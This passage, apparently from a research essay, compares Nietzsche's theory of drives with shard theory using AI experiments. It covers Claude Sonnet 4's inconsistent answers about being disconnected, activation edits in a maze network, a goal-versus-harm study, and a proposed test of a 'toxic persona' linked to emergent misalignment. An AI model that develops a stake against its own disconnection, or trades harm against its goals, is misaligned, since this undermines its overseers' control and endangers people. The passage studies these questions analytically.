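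In an example closer to a conflict of motives, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. Two motives of nearly equal strength could cause this if their bids only set the probability of each response, but so could the lack of any settled motive.

### Whether one motive changes what another sees

In Nietzsche's account, one motive can change how the object of another appears. None of these experiments was designed to test this, but two are relevant to it.

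In the maze network, subtracting the activations linked to cheese often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. A motive and the perception of its object can therefore be hard to separate in a trained network. But this result concerns a motive and its own object, whereas Nietzsche's claim would require that strengthening the pursuit of the corner changed how the network represented the cheese. Mini and colleagues were surprised that their two edits did not interfere with each other, which gives no sign of such an influence.

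Jaipersaud and Creager's sum provides a similar test. If a strong attachment to a goal made harm look less serious, the severity of the harm should matter less when the goal is more important. Adding a term for this interaction increased the variation explained only slightly, from 56% to 59%. In a more flexible model, which estimated the effect of each goal and harm separately, an interaction raised the figure from 81% to 89%, so the two are not completely independent. Still, in both models, simply adding the effects of goal and harm accounted for most of the explained variation.

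A more direct test would be to strengthen an activity pattern that researchers can already manipulate, such as the "toxic persona" behind some emergent misalignment, and measure whether the model's internal representation of a harm changes before the model makes any decision. If the model represented the harm as less severe, that would resemble one of Nietzsche's drives imposing its perspective on the others. If the representation stayed the same and the model was only more willing to cause the harm, shard theory's simpler account of bids would be enough to explain the result.
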